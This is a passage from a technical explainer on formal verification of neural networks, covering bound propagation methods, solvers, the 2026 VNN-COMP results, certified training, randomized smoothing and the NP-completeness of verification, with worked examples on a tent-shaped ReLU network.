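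An equivalence property compares two networks, f and g, on the same input. It can require exactly equal outputs, the same predicted class, or outputs that differ by at most a tolerance δ, so that |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ δ for every output i and every x in some set. The tolerance is useful when comparing a network with a copy whose weights are rounded to save memory.

### A set that the system never leaves

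A controller acts repeatedly, and a harmless action now can make a crash unavoidable later. Suppose z is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and it must stay between −1 and 1. Without steering, the distance doubles at each step. The controller can subtract at most ½, so the next position is

z′ = 2z − c(z), where c(z) = max(−½, min(½, 2z)).

A vehicle can start inside the lane and still leave it. From z = 0.6, it moves to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1.3, which is outside the lane. If |z| ≤ ½, however, the next position also satisfies |z′| ≤ ½, so a vehicle that starts in this range never leaves it.

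A safety certificate is a function h that picks out such a set. With h(z) = |z| − ½, the set consists of the states where h(z) ≤ 0, and we have to prove two things:

- If h(z) ≤ 0, then z is within the lane.
- If h(z) ≤ 0, then h(z′) ≤ 0.

By induction, these one-step statements cover a journey of any length. In the competition's version of this problem, h is itself a trained network, and the states have between two and six dimensions. The proposers combine the controller and the equations of motion into a single network, which a verifier must check over the entire bounded state space. The best tools proved six of the twelve certificates and refuted the other six. A proved certificate guarantees safety only on the assumption that the equations of motion accurately describe the real world.

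### Probabilities of text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can lead to many texts, so claims about the model are naturally stated as probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) provides a notation for such claims. For example, P≤0.01(F φ) means that the probability of eventually reaching a state that satisfies φ is at most 1 per cent.

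*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks such claims for a single prompt and a fixed number of tokens. The user provides a function that scores each text, for instance by counting male and female terms. At each step, the paper's tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, up to a maximum of k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that it doesn't explore. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a system, then computes the exact probability of φ in the resulting tree.

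Gross and colleagues give α = 0.9 and k = 3 as suitable values for Google's Gemma model. Over ten tokens, these values leave at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete texts. But if the kept tokens cover exactly 90 per cent of the probability at each step, those texts cover only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the total probability. If φ has probability 2 per cent in the tree, its true probability could be anywhere from 2 to 67 per cent, because the other 65 per cent is unexplored. A result of zero excludes φ only from the likely texts, and people often worry about rare outputs. The result also depends on the scoring function, and counting gendered words is a crude measure of bias.

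### VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers need a common language for properties. The competition stores networks in ONNX, a standard file format, and properties in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input array and one output array. It also had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that different tools accepted incompatible variants.

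To compare two runs or two networks, people first had to merge them into one large network. One benchmark has a controller for taxiing aircraft whose acceptable output depends on its input, so the proposers added connections that copy the input to the output. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file then differs from the file that runs in practice, and that a verifier can't easily reuse results about one copy of a network for another.

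Version 2.0 can express such properties directly. The following query tests whether a higher income can lower an applicant's credit score. Each applicant has two inputs, income and debt. I've left out the version number and the input ranges.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
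(assert (<= X[0] A[0]))
(assert (== X[1] A[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] B[0]))
```

The query describes a counterexample in which two applicants have the same debt, but the one with the higher income gets the lower score. If no values satisfy all three assertions, the score never falls as income rises. The line with `equal-to` declares that f and g are the same network. `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside a network, such as the output of an encoder, but they can't use functions like sine and cosine. Any such function that a property needs must be built into the network.

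Each variable has a type. With `float32`, the query is about 32-bit floating-point numbers. With `real`, the user allows the verifier to calculate with exact real numbers, although the deployed network will round. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, so the language rejects a query that mixes two kinds of arithmetic.

In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the constraints by up to a small, fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly.

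Roy and colleagues formalised the language in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its grammar, types and meaning fit together. Others can use the same definitions to prove that a verifier, or a program that generates queries, is correct. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so the Agda version takes the meaning of a network file as a parameter. It defines what a query means once someone has defined what the network computes.

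Every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version 2.0 specification. Some benchmarks in the second track had only a version 2.0 specification, including new sets of ACAS Xu queries about monotonicity and isomorphic networks.

### From a question to a box

Suppose a chatbot must admit that it is not human whenever a user asks. EU legislation contains a requirement of this kind, and it partly motivated the safeNLP benchmark. The difficulty is that there are countless ways to ask. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method behind the benchmark, which turns the requirement into a query as follows:

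1. Take a question such as "Are you a robot?" from a dataset.
2. Generate variants of it, including typos ("Are you a robt?"), changes to individual words, and rephrasings written by a language model.
3. Turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, its embedding, with a network trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together.
4. For each of the 30 positions, find the smallest value lᵢ and the largest value uᵢ among the variants. These limits define a box.
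5. Ask a verifier to prove that a small classifier N recognises every point in the box as a question about being human:

N_yes(v) > N_no(v) for every v with lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for all i.

The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The benchmark contains 1,080 such boxes, some of them for a second classifier that recognises medical questions. Two tools proved 418 of the queries and refuted the other 662.

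Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, because sentences are discrete and the box is continuous. The box also includes points far from all the variants it was built around. If embeddings had only two numbers, three variants at (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9) would lie on a line, but the smallest box around them would be a square that includes the corner (0.1, 0.9), which is far from all three. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and 20 variants can occupy at most 20 of them. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no user could produce, so the 662 refutations can't be counted as 662 questions that the classifier gets wrong.

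The box can also leave out sentences it should contain. If someone phrases the question unlike any of the variants, its embedding may lie outside the box, and the proof doesn't apply. A larger box would include more of these sentences, but the property would be harder to prove and more likely to be false. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from variants included more of these sentences, and made the property easier to prove, than regions of a fixed size around each sentence. Their method can also rotate a box to fit the variants more closely, which would help with the three points on a line.

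A box can also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot. If this sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Simple edits can cause the same problem. Casadio and colleagues didn't add negations to the medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" describes a different patient from "pain when straightening knee".

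We can check whether a particular sentence falls in the box by computing its embedding, but we can't list all the sentences that do. To meet the requirement, the chatbot must also answer the question honestly once it has recognised it.

### Truth, harm and intention

A robustness theorem needs a set of acceptable outputs that we can describe with arithmetic. A fixed set of token sequences can't define "truthful", because a sentence like "the bridge is open" can be true in the morning and false in the afternoon. A formal definition would need a model of the world and a rule for interpreting sentences in that model.

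Whether information is harmful depends on who reads it. The maximum safe dose of a drug is useful information for a nurse and dangerous information for someone planning an overdose, and it may be impossible to tell from the request which of them is asking. The information needed to identify a user's intention is often missing altogether. A user who writes "delete the old files" has some files in mind, but the instruction doesn't specify whether last month's tax return is one of them. Similarly, the same picture can be an honest record in one context and a deception in another.

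Even the more modest idea that two sentences mean the same has no precise definition. Casadio and colleagues note that similarity of meaning can be subjective and depend on context, so they approximate it with a trained network. Nobody has yet proposed a formal definition of truthfulness or harmlessness that is precise enough for a verifier and that people generally accept as capturing what they mean, though this doesn't show that such a definition is impossible.

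### What people specify instead

One response is to prove only part of what we want. The ACAS Xu property is a partial specification, since it forbids one clearly wrong answer without defining the right one. For a language model, we could require that a reply never contains a certain password, or that it always follows a given file format. These properties are precise and sometimes valuable, but they leave a lot of room for bad behaviour. For example, a reply can still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.

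Another response is to learn the specification from examples. In one competition benchmark, researchers trained a network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Each query is to prove that a classifier recognises every image that this generator can produce from a given digit and a small range of settings. Several tools proved 64 of the 72 queries and refuted the rest. The generated images are closer to real handwriting than images made by changing each pixel independently. But the guarantee depends on the generator and does not cover slanted digits that it cannot produce. Using a trained judge to define "harmless" would raise a more serious version of the same problem, because a proof that every reply gets a high score from the judge would not rule out harmful replies that the judge wrongly approves.

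A third approach specifies what a system does instead of what it writes. Suppose a language model can make payments, but only through an ordinary program that keeps a running total t, starting at 0. The program allows a payment a ≥ 0 only if t + a ≤ 100, and then adds a to t. The total can never exceed 100, because it starts at 0 and no permitted payment takes it above 100. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for any weights and any prompt, provided the model has no other way to pay. Limiting each payment to 100 would be weaker, since the model could still make a hundred payments of 99.

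Actions are easier to specify because they have definite fields, such as an amount and a recipient. But the payment rule still allows the model to send the full 100 to a fraudster, and a rule against that would have to define "fraudster". Rules about actions also help little when the text itself causes the harm, as when someone follows a model's bad medical advice.

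## Bounding the outputs of a trained network

The claim that T(z) ≤ 1 for every z between 0 and 1 is simple enough to work through by hand with each of the main verification methods. Each method takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs (usually a box) and a property of the outputs. Some methods compute bounds on the outputs, which may be too loose to prove the property. Others run until they prove or disprove it, or run out of time.

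### Intervals

Interval bound propagation starts from the input box and computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. If each input xⱼ of an affine layer lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ, then output i lies within Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ of Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

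For T(z) = 2ρ(z) − 2ρ(2z − 1), the first ReLU's input, z, is between 0 and 1, and the second's, 2z − 1, is between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs therefore return values between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −2 and 2. Reaching 2 would require ρ(z) = 1, which happens only at z = 1, and ρ(2z − 1) = 0, which happens only when z is at most ½. No z meets both conditions, but the two ranges don't show that both values depend on the same z.

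The error grows with depth. If we apply T to its own output, the second copy receives the range from −2 to 2, and its computed upper limit is 4. The limit is 8 after a third copy and 1,024 after a tenth, although the true maximum is still 1.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps the dependence on z. Write p for 2z − 1. Since z is never negative here, ρ(z) is just z, and T(z) = 2z − 2ρ(p). To bound T from above we need something that is never larger than ρ(p). Any line αp with α between 0 and 1 will do, because it is at most p when p is positive and at most 0 when p is negative. Substituting it gives

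T(z) ≤ 2z − 2α(2z − 1) = 2α + (2 − 4α)z.

The right side is linear in z, so its largest value is at one end of the range, either 2α at z = 0 or 2 − 2α at z = 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is 2, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, z cancels and the bound is 1, which proves the claim.

A lower bound on T requires a line above ρ(p). The line through the graph's endpoints, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), is (p + 1)/2, which equals z. So T(z) ≥ 2z − 2z = 0, and this bound is also exact.

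Replacing a function with simpler limits like these is called relaxation. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies it to networks of any depth. To find an upper bound on an output, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find a range from l to u for the input of every ReLU, by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. If the range doesn't cross 0, the ReLU is stable and acts as a linear function, so it needs no relaxation.
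2. Write the output as a linear expression in the results of the last layer of ReLUs.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU with a line, either the upper line u(p − l)/(u − l) if its coefficient is positive, or a lower line αp if its coefficient is negative.
4. Substitute the affine map that produced p, and repeat until the expression contains only the network's inputs.
5. Take the largest value of this expression over the box.

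The original version sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, and both values give a bound of 2 for T. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by following a gradient, much as training adjusts weights. The bound for T is 2 − 2α from α = 0 to α = ½, so increasing α from 0 improves the bound until α reaches ½. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the adjustment stops early, though it may be loose.

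The best slope depends on the property. To prove T(z) ≤ 2z, we need α = 0 rather than α = ½. Linear bounds usually fail when a box is large enough to make many ReLUs unstable, because each relaxation adds some error and there may be no single choice of slopes that works for every input in the box.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set defined by a centre and several vectors, called generators. It contains every point obtained by adding to the centre a multiple of each generator, with each multiple between −1 and 1. Here z ranges from 0 to 1 and is written as ½ + ½ε₁, where ε₁ is any number between −1 and 1. Affine maps transform zonotopes exactly, so p = 2z − 1 becomes ε₁. Both expressions use the same ε₁, which preserves the relation between z and p.

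An unstable ReLU needs one new generator for the approximation error. For p between −1 and 1, ρ(p) lies between ½p and ½p + ½, so we write it as ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂. Then

T = 2(½ + ½ε₁) − 2(½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂) = ½ − ½ε₂,

which lies between 0 and 1. The result is exact, and it remains exact however many copies of T we chain together, because each copy passes on a range from 0 to 1.

Zonotopes use the same slope for the upper and lower bounds, so they can't adapt to the property as α-CROWN can. The zonotope above allows T(z) − 2z to be as large as 1, so it doesn't prove that T(z) ≤ 2z. Each unstable ReLU also adds a generator, which takes up memory in large networks.

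Athavale and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, ρ(x₁ + x₂) + ρ(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1. They get bounds of 0 and 3 because they allow twice as much error as the second ReLU needs. Allowing only the necessary error gives 0 and 2.5. The true range is 0 to 2, so both pairs of bounds are sound, but neither is tight enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2.

### Branch and bound

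When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. It discards the cases it has proved and splits the others again. It can split either the range of inputs or the state of a ReLU, which is active or inactive.

Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. With plain intervals, nine pieces of the range from 0 to 1 are enough to prove T(z) ≤ 1.01. But no number of pieces is enough to prove T(z) ≤ 1, because the interval bound on a piece from ½ to ½ + w is 1 + 2w, which is always greater than 1. Splitting is also infeasible for whole images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels creates 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

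For larger networks, verifiers usually split on whether an unstable ReLU is off (p ≤ 0) or on (p ≥ 0). In the first case T(z) = 2z, and in the second T(z) = 2 − 2z. Each expression is at most 1 in its own case, but the last step of CROWN maximises over the whole box from 0 to 1, where each reaches 2. To get the bound of 1, the method also has to use the constraint p ≤ 0 in the first case and p ≥ 0 in the second.

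β-CROWN does this by adding a multiple of the condition. In the first case −p is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0,

T(z) = 2z ≤ 2z + β(−p) = β + (2 − 2β)z.

With β = 1 the bound is 1. In the second case p is never negative, and adding βp to 2 − 2z likewise gives a bound of 1. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes using gradients, so it can process thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor without calling a separate solver for each.

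Verifiers also look for counterexamples, because splitting cannot prove a false property. The usual search starts from a point in the box, takes small steps in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and moves back to the edge whenever it leaves the box. For the false claim T(z) ≤ 0.99, searches from z = 0.3 and z = 0.9 both move toward ½ and find a violation near it.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because fixing the state of every unstable ReLU makes the network affine in each case, and linear programming can then decide the property exactly. The number of cases can double with each split, so the method typically fails by running out of time.

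A good verifier therefore avoids splitting where it can. α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines the methods above, also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that relate several neurons at once. In 2025 its developers added a way to discard the part of a case that a loose bound already proves. For instance, T(z) ≤ 2z proves our claim for z up to ½, and T(z) ≤ 2 − 2z proves it for the rest, so the two bounds together prove the claim even though each is too loose alone. The developers estimate in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that this can cut the running time by more than half for some proofs about the stability of controllers.

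### Solvers

Constraint-based methods, the other branch of the field in Albarghouthi's division, start from a description of a counterexample. For T, we need numbers z, p and q such that

0 ≤ z ≤ 1, p = 2z − 1, q = ρ(p) and 2z − 2q > 1.

All of these conditions are linear except q = ρ(p). Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear constraints. It first ignores the ReLU condition and might find z = 1, p = 1, q = 0, which satisfies the other conditions. It then tries to repair q = ρ(p) by setting q to 1, but this makes the output 0, which violates the last condition. Changing another variable to fix that may break the ReLU condition again. If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. With p ≤ 0 and q = 0, the conditions require both z ≤ ½ and z > ½. With p ≥ 0 and q = p, they require both z ≥ ½ and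 z < ½. Neither case has a solution, so there is no counterexample and the claim is true.

Waiting to split can save a lot of work, because many ReLUs do not matter for a given property. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, added better bounds and a way to divide a query among many processors.

Another approach is to give the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. We introduce a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and replace q = ρ(p) with

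q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ d and q ≤ p + 1 − d.

If d is 0, these inequalities force q = 0 and p ≤ 0. If d is 1, they force q = p and p ≥ 0. The numbers in the last two inequalities come from the limits −1 and 1 on p, so a solver needs bounds on p before it starts, and tighter bounds shorten its search.

These solvers are complete, but they slow down badly as the number of unstable ReLUs grows. The methods have also become harder to tell apart because some tools combine them. α,β-CROWN calls a mixed-integer solver for small networks. NeuralSAT combines bound propagation with a technique from Boolean solvers, recording each impossible combination of ReLU states so that it never tries that combination again.

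In 2017, Reluplex took between seconds and days on queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and didn't finish some of them. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all of these queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, is the best public measure of what they can do. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries with a time limit per query. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and "unknown" earns nothing. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops the benchmarks with the most queries from dominating the total.

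Not all of the thirteen tools that took part in 2026 are strictly verifiers. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation.

The regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Besides image classifiers, they include aircraft controllers, a malware detector and networks that predict power flow in an electrical grid.

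α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 queries, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool written mostly by a language model, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. In the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 queries.

The average conceals large differences between benchmarks. This table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of them:

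| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-grid networks | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
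| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about the largest network, VGG-16, but left 77 open for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer queries allow every pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations, such as softmax, that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who proposed the transformer benchmark had also removed queries that a basic method could easily prove or for which a search quickly found a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. No rival tool refuted any of these results, but the competition doesn't check proofs, so we don't know whether they are all correct.

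The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, and no tool proved a single property of them.

One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much branching adds. It is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if they fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. A simple search is therefore enough for most false properties, and the more elaborate methods are mainly needed for true ones. The need for them also varies by benchmark. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries about malware, but it proved nothing about the CIFAR-100 classifiers, because the benchmark's proposers had filtered out everything that basic CROWN could prove.

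α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, settling 2,575 queries with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The increase to 3,164 doesn't measure progress, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. α,β-CROWN's score was about 98 per cent of the maximum in both years, but the score only compares a tool with its rivals, so it wouldn't change if they all improved equally. Both reports suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year. In both years, the leading approach combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

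### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For example, the expressions ρ(z) and 3ρ(z) − 2ρ(z) are equal, but when z lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 to 1 for the first and −2 to 3 for the second. Both have the same loss on every example, so the loss used in ordinary training does not favor the first.

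Certified training changes the loss to favour networks with tight bounds. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on the class scores over a small box around the image. It then calculates the loss with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. This worst-case loss is built from sums, absolute values and maxima, so training can reduce it by backpropagation. If it is low enough, the bounds prove that the network is robust on that box.

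Training on the interval loss alone tends to produce networks with poor accuracy. MTL-IBP therefore uses a weighted average of the interval loss, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the loss at the worst input a quick search can find, which underestimates it. The resulting networks are too complicated for interval bounds to prove much about, but they are still easier to verify than ordinary ones, so branch and bound can prove properties that interval bounds cannot.

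Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks trained in this way. α,β-CROWN tried to prove local robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
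| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 means that each of these numbers can change by up to 2, in any combination. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers, which means this radius allows up to 5³⁰⁷² different images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. A person would not normally notice the difference between any of them and the original. A radius of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the full range.

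These radii cover many images but few of the changes that happen in practice. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change the pixel values along a sharp edge by 100 or more, which puts the new image far outside the box. Placing a sticker on a road sign also moves its image far outside the box.

Networks with this guarantee are less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, which easily exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. The network in the first row classifies about 84 per cent of the images correctly and is provably robust on 66 per cent. At the larger radius, the network misclassifies more than 40 per cent of unaltered images.

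A timeout counts against certified accuracy, although the property may well be true. The true share of images that are correctly classified and robust could be anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent for the network in the first row, and from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent for the wide network. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it might be the more robust of the two.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, a total of nearly five weeks of computing time. The competition's organisers included 60 of these queries, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, as a separate benchmark, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

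### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far analyze a network's internals. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it can handle much larger ones, but it changes both the classifier and the kind of guarantee.

Given a classifier f, we define a new classifier g. To classify x, we add random noise to every number in x many times, run f on each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives class A on a share P of all possible noisy copies, and P is more than half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g returns A for every input within a distance

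R = σΦ⁻¹(P)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof relies on the fact that if we move x by a distance d that is small compared with σ, the cloud of noisy copies around it still mostly overlaps the old cloud. Since f outputs A on much of the old cloud, it must also output A on much of the new one. In the worst case, f outputs A only on one side of a flat boundary and we move x straight towards the other side. The share of A then falls from P to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − d/σ), which stays above one half if d < σΦ⁻¹(P).

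For example, if σ = 0.5 and P = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(P) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If we move x by 0.5, the share of A is still at least Φ(0.28), or about 61 per cent, so g gives the same answer.

We can't measure P exactly, because that would require running f on infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 random samples per image to calculate a lower limit for P that is correct with 99.9 per cent confidence. The theorem is proved, but each certificate based on it has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, so we should expect up to ten wrong certificates across 10,000 images. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 samples agree, the lower limit for P is only about 0.99993 and R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Increasing σ raises the maximum radius, but more noise makes the images harder for f to recognise.

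The guarantee applies to g, not to f used by itself. Using g also takes much more computation than using f, since each answer requires many runs of f.

In return, smoothing works on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a distance of 0.5, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using an existing image-generation model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

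These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the sets of allowed changes have different shapes. A distance of 0.5 allows a single number in an image to change by half of its full range, which a radius of 8/255 does not allow. But a classifier typically receives an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 numbers, and if they all change by the same amount, a distance of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of 1/255.

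## Why proofs about trained networks become expensive

Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle any query about a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases. Some of this running time is due to current tools and may fall as they improve. The rest follows from theorems, some of which apply to every possible verifier and others only to certain kinds of methods.

### Many pieces from few neurons

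The tent function T rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Applying T again therefore produces a complete tent over each half, so T(T(z)) has four straight pieces. Each further copy of T doubles the number of pieces, so k copies produce 2ᵏ pieces with only 2k ReLUs. Thirty copies have 60 ReLUs and more than a billion pieces.

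This growth requires depth. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each ReLU bends the graph at at most one point, so n ReLUs give at most n + 1 pieces. Such a network would need over a billion ReLUs to match the thirty copies.

A verifier doesn't have to check every piece separately. T maps the range from 0 to 1 into itself, so thirty copies do too, and their output never exceeds 1. Having many pieces makes verification hard only when no short argument covers many of them at once.

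### Logic puzzles as networks

Some networks almost certainly have no such argument, and we can build them from 3-SAT, a standard problem about Boolean formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations, and we can assume the three variables are different. The problem is to decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that always does this in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

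To turn a formula into a network, we give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The output y is the sum of two kinds of terms:

- Each clause contributes a ReLU that is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. For the clause above, this is ρ(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), or ρ(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).
- Each variable contributes a tent T(xᵢ), which is 0 only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.

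Without the tents, we could set every input to ½. Each clause would then give ρ(1 − 1½) = 0, as if it were true, even if no true/false assignment satisfies the formula.

No term is negative, so y is 0 only if every term is 0. That means every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "y > 0 for every input in the box" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution. With n variables and m clauses, the network has one hidden layer of m + 2n ReLUs, so it is easy to construct. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

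Allowing approximate answers doesn't help. If the formula has no solution, rounding each xᵢ of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. Let dᵢ be the distance xᵢ moves. Before rounding, the three literals of that clause had the values dᵢ of their variables, so its ReLU was at least 1 minus the sum of those three values. The tents add 2dᵢ for every variable, which at least makes up for the amount subtracted, so y was at least 1. The smallest value of y is therefore either 0 or at least 1, and a sound lower bound that was always within ½ of the true minimum would also solve 3-SAT.

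In the other direction, every false property of a ReLU network has a short disproof. It lists which ReLUs are on and which are off at some counterexample, and linear programming then quickly finds an input that violates the property, as it does for a single case in branch and bound. Searching for a counterexample is therefore NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as 3-SAT and no harder. Proving a property true is coNP-complete, like deciding whether two Łukasiewicz formulas are equivalent. Katz and colleagues published the first NP-completeness proof with Reluplex in 2017, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

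### What NP-completeness leaves open

Unless P = NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks. But the theorem doesn't establish a size at which verification fails, or whether the networks people train belong to such a family. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Ladner and colleagues include sat_relu, a set of queries based on the link with 3-SAT, among the competition's benchmarks. Most of the other networks in the competition come from practical tasks, and the best tool settled the great majority of the queries.

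Verification can also be much easier when there are few inputs. Fifty ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off states, about 10¹⁵. But if they form a single layer with five inputs, the boundaries where they switch divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 regions. For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of ReLUs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, which may partly explain why the best tools can now handle them.

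A timeout is much weaker evidence than a theorem. It shows that one program didn't finish on one machine, and a better way to choose splits could change the result.

### Limits of the cheap methods

Other theorems apply only to fast methods that don't split. For intervals, we can prove a simple one here. Consider any network with one input and one hidden layer:

f(z) = c + Σᵢ aᵢρ(wᵢz + bᵢ).

As z goes from 0 to 1, each ReLU either never falls or never rises, so the width of its range equals the total distance it moves. Interval arithmetic multiplies each width by |aᵢ| and adds the results. The output f can't move further in total than its terms do together, so the computed range is at least as wide as the total distance f moves up and down. T rises by 1 and falls by 1, so any network of this form that computes T gets a computed range at least 2 wide, while the true range is 1 wide. Interval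 arithmetic alone therefore can't prove that 0 ≤ T(z) ≤ 1 for any such network.

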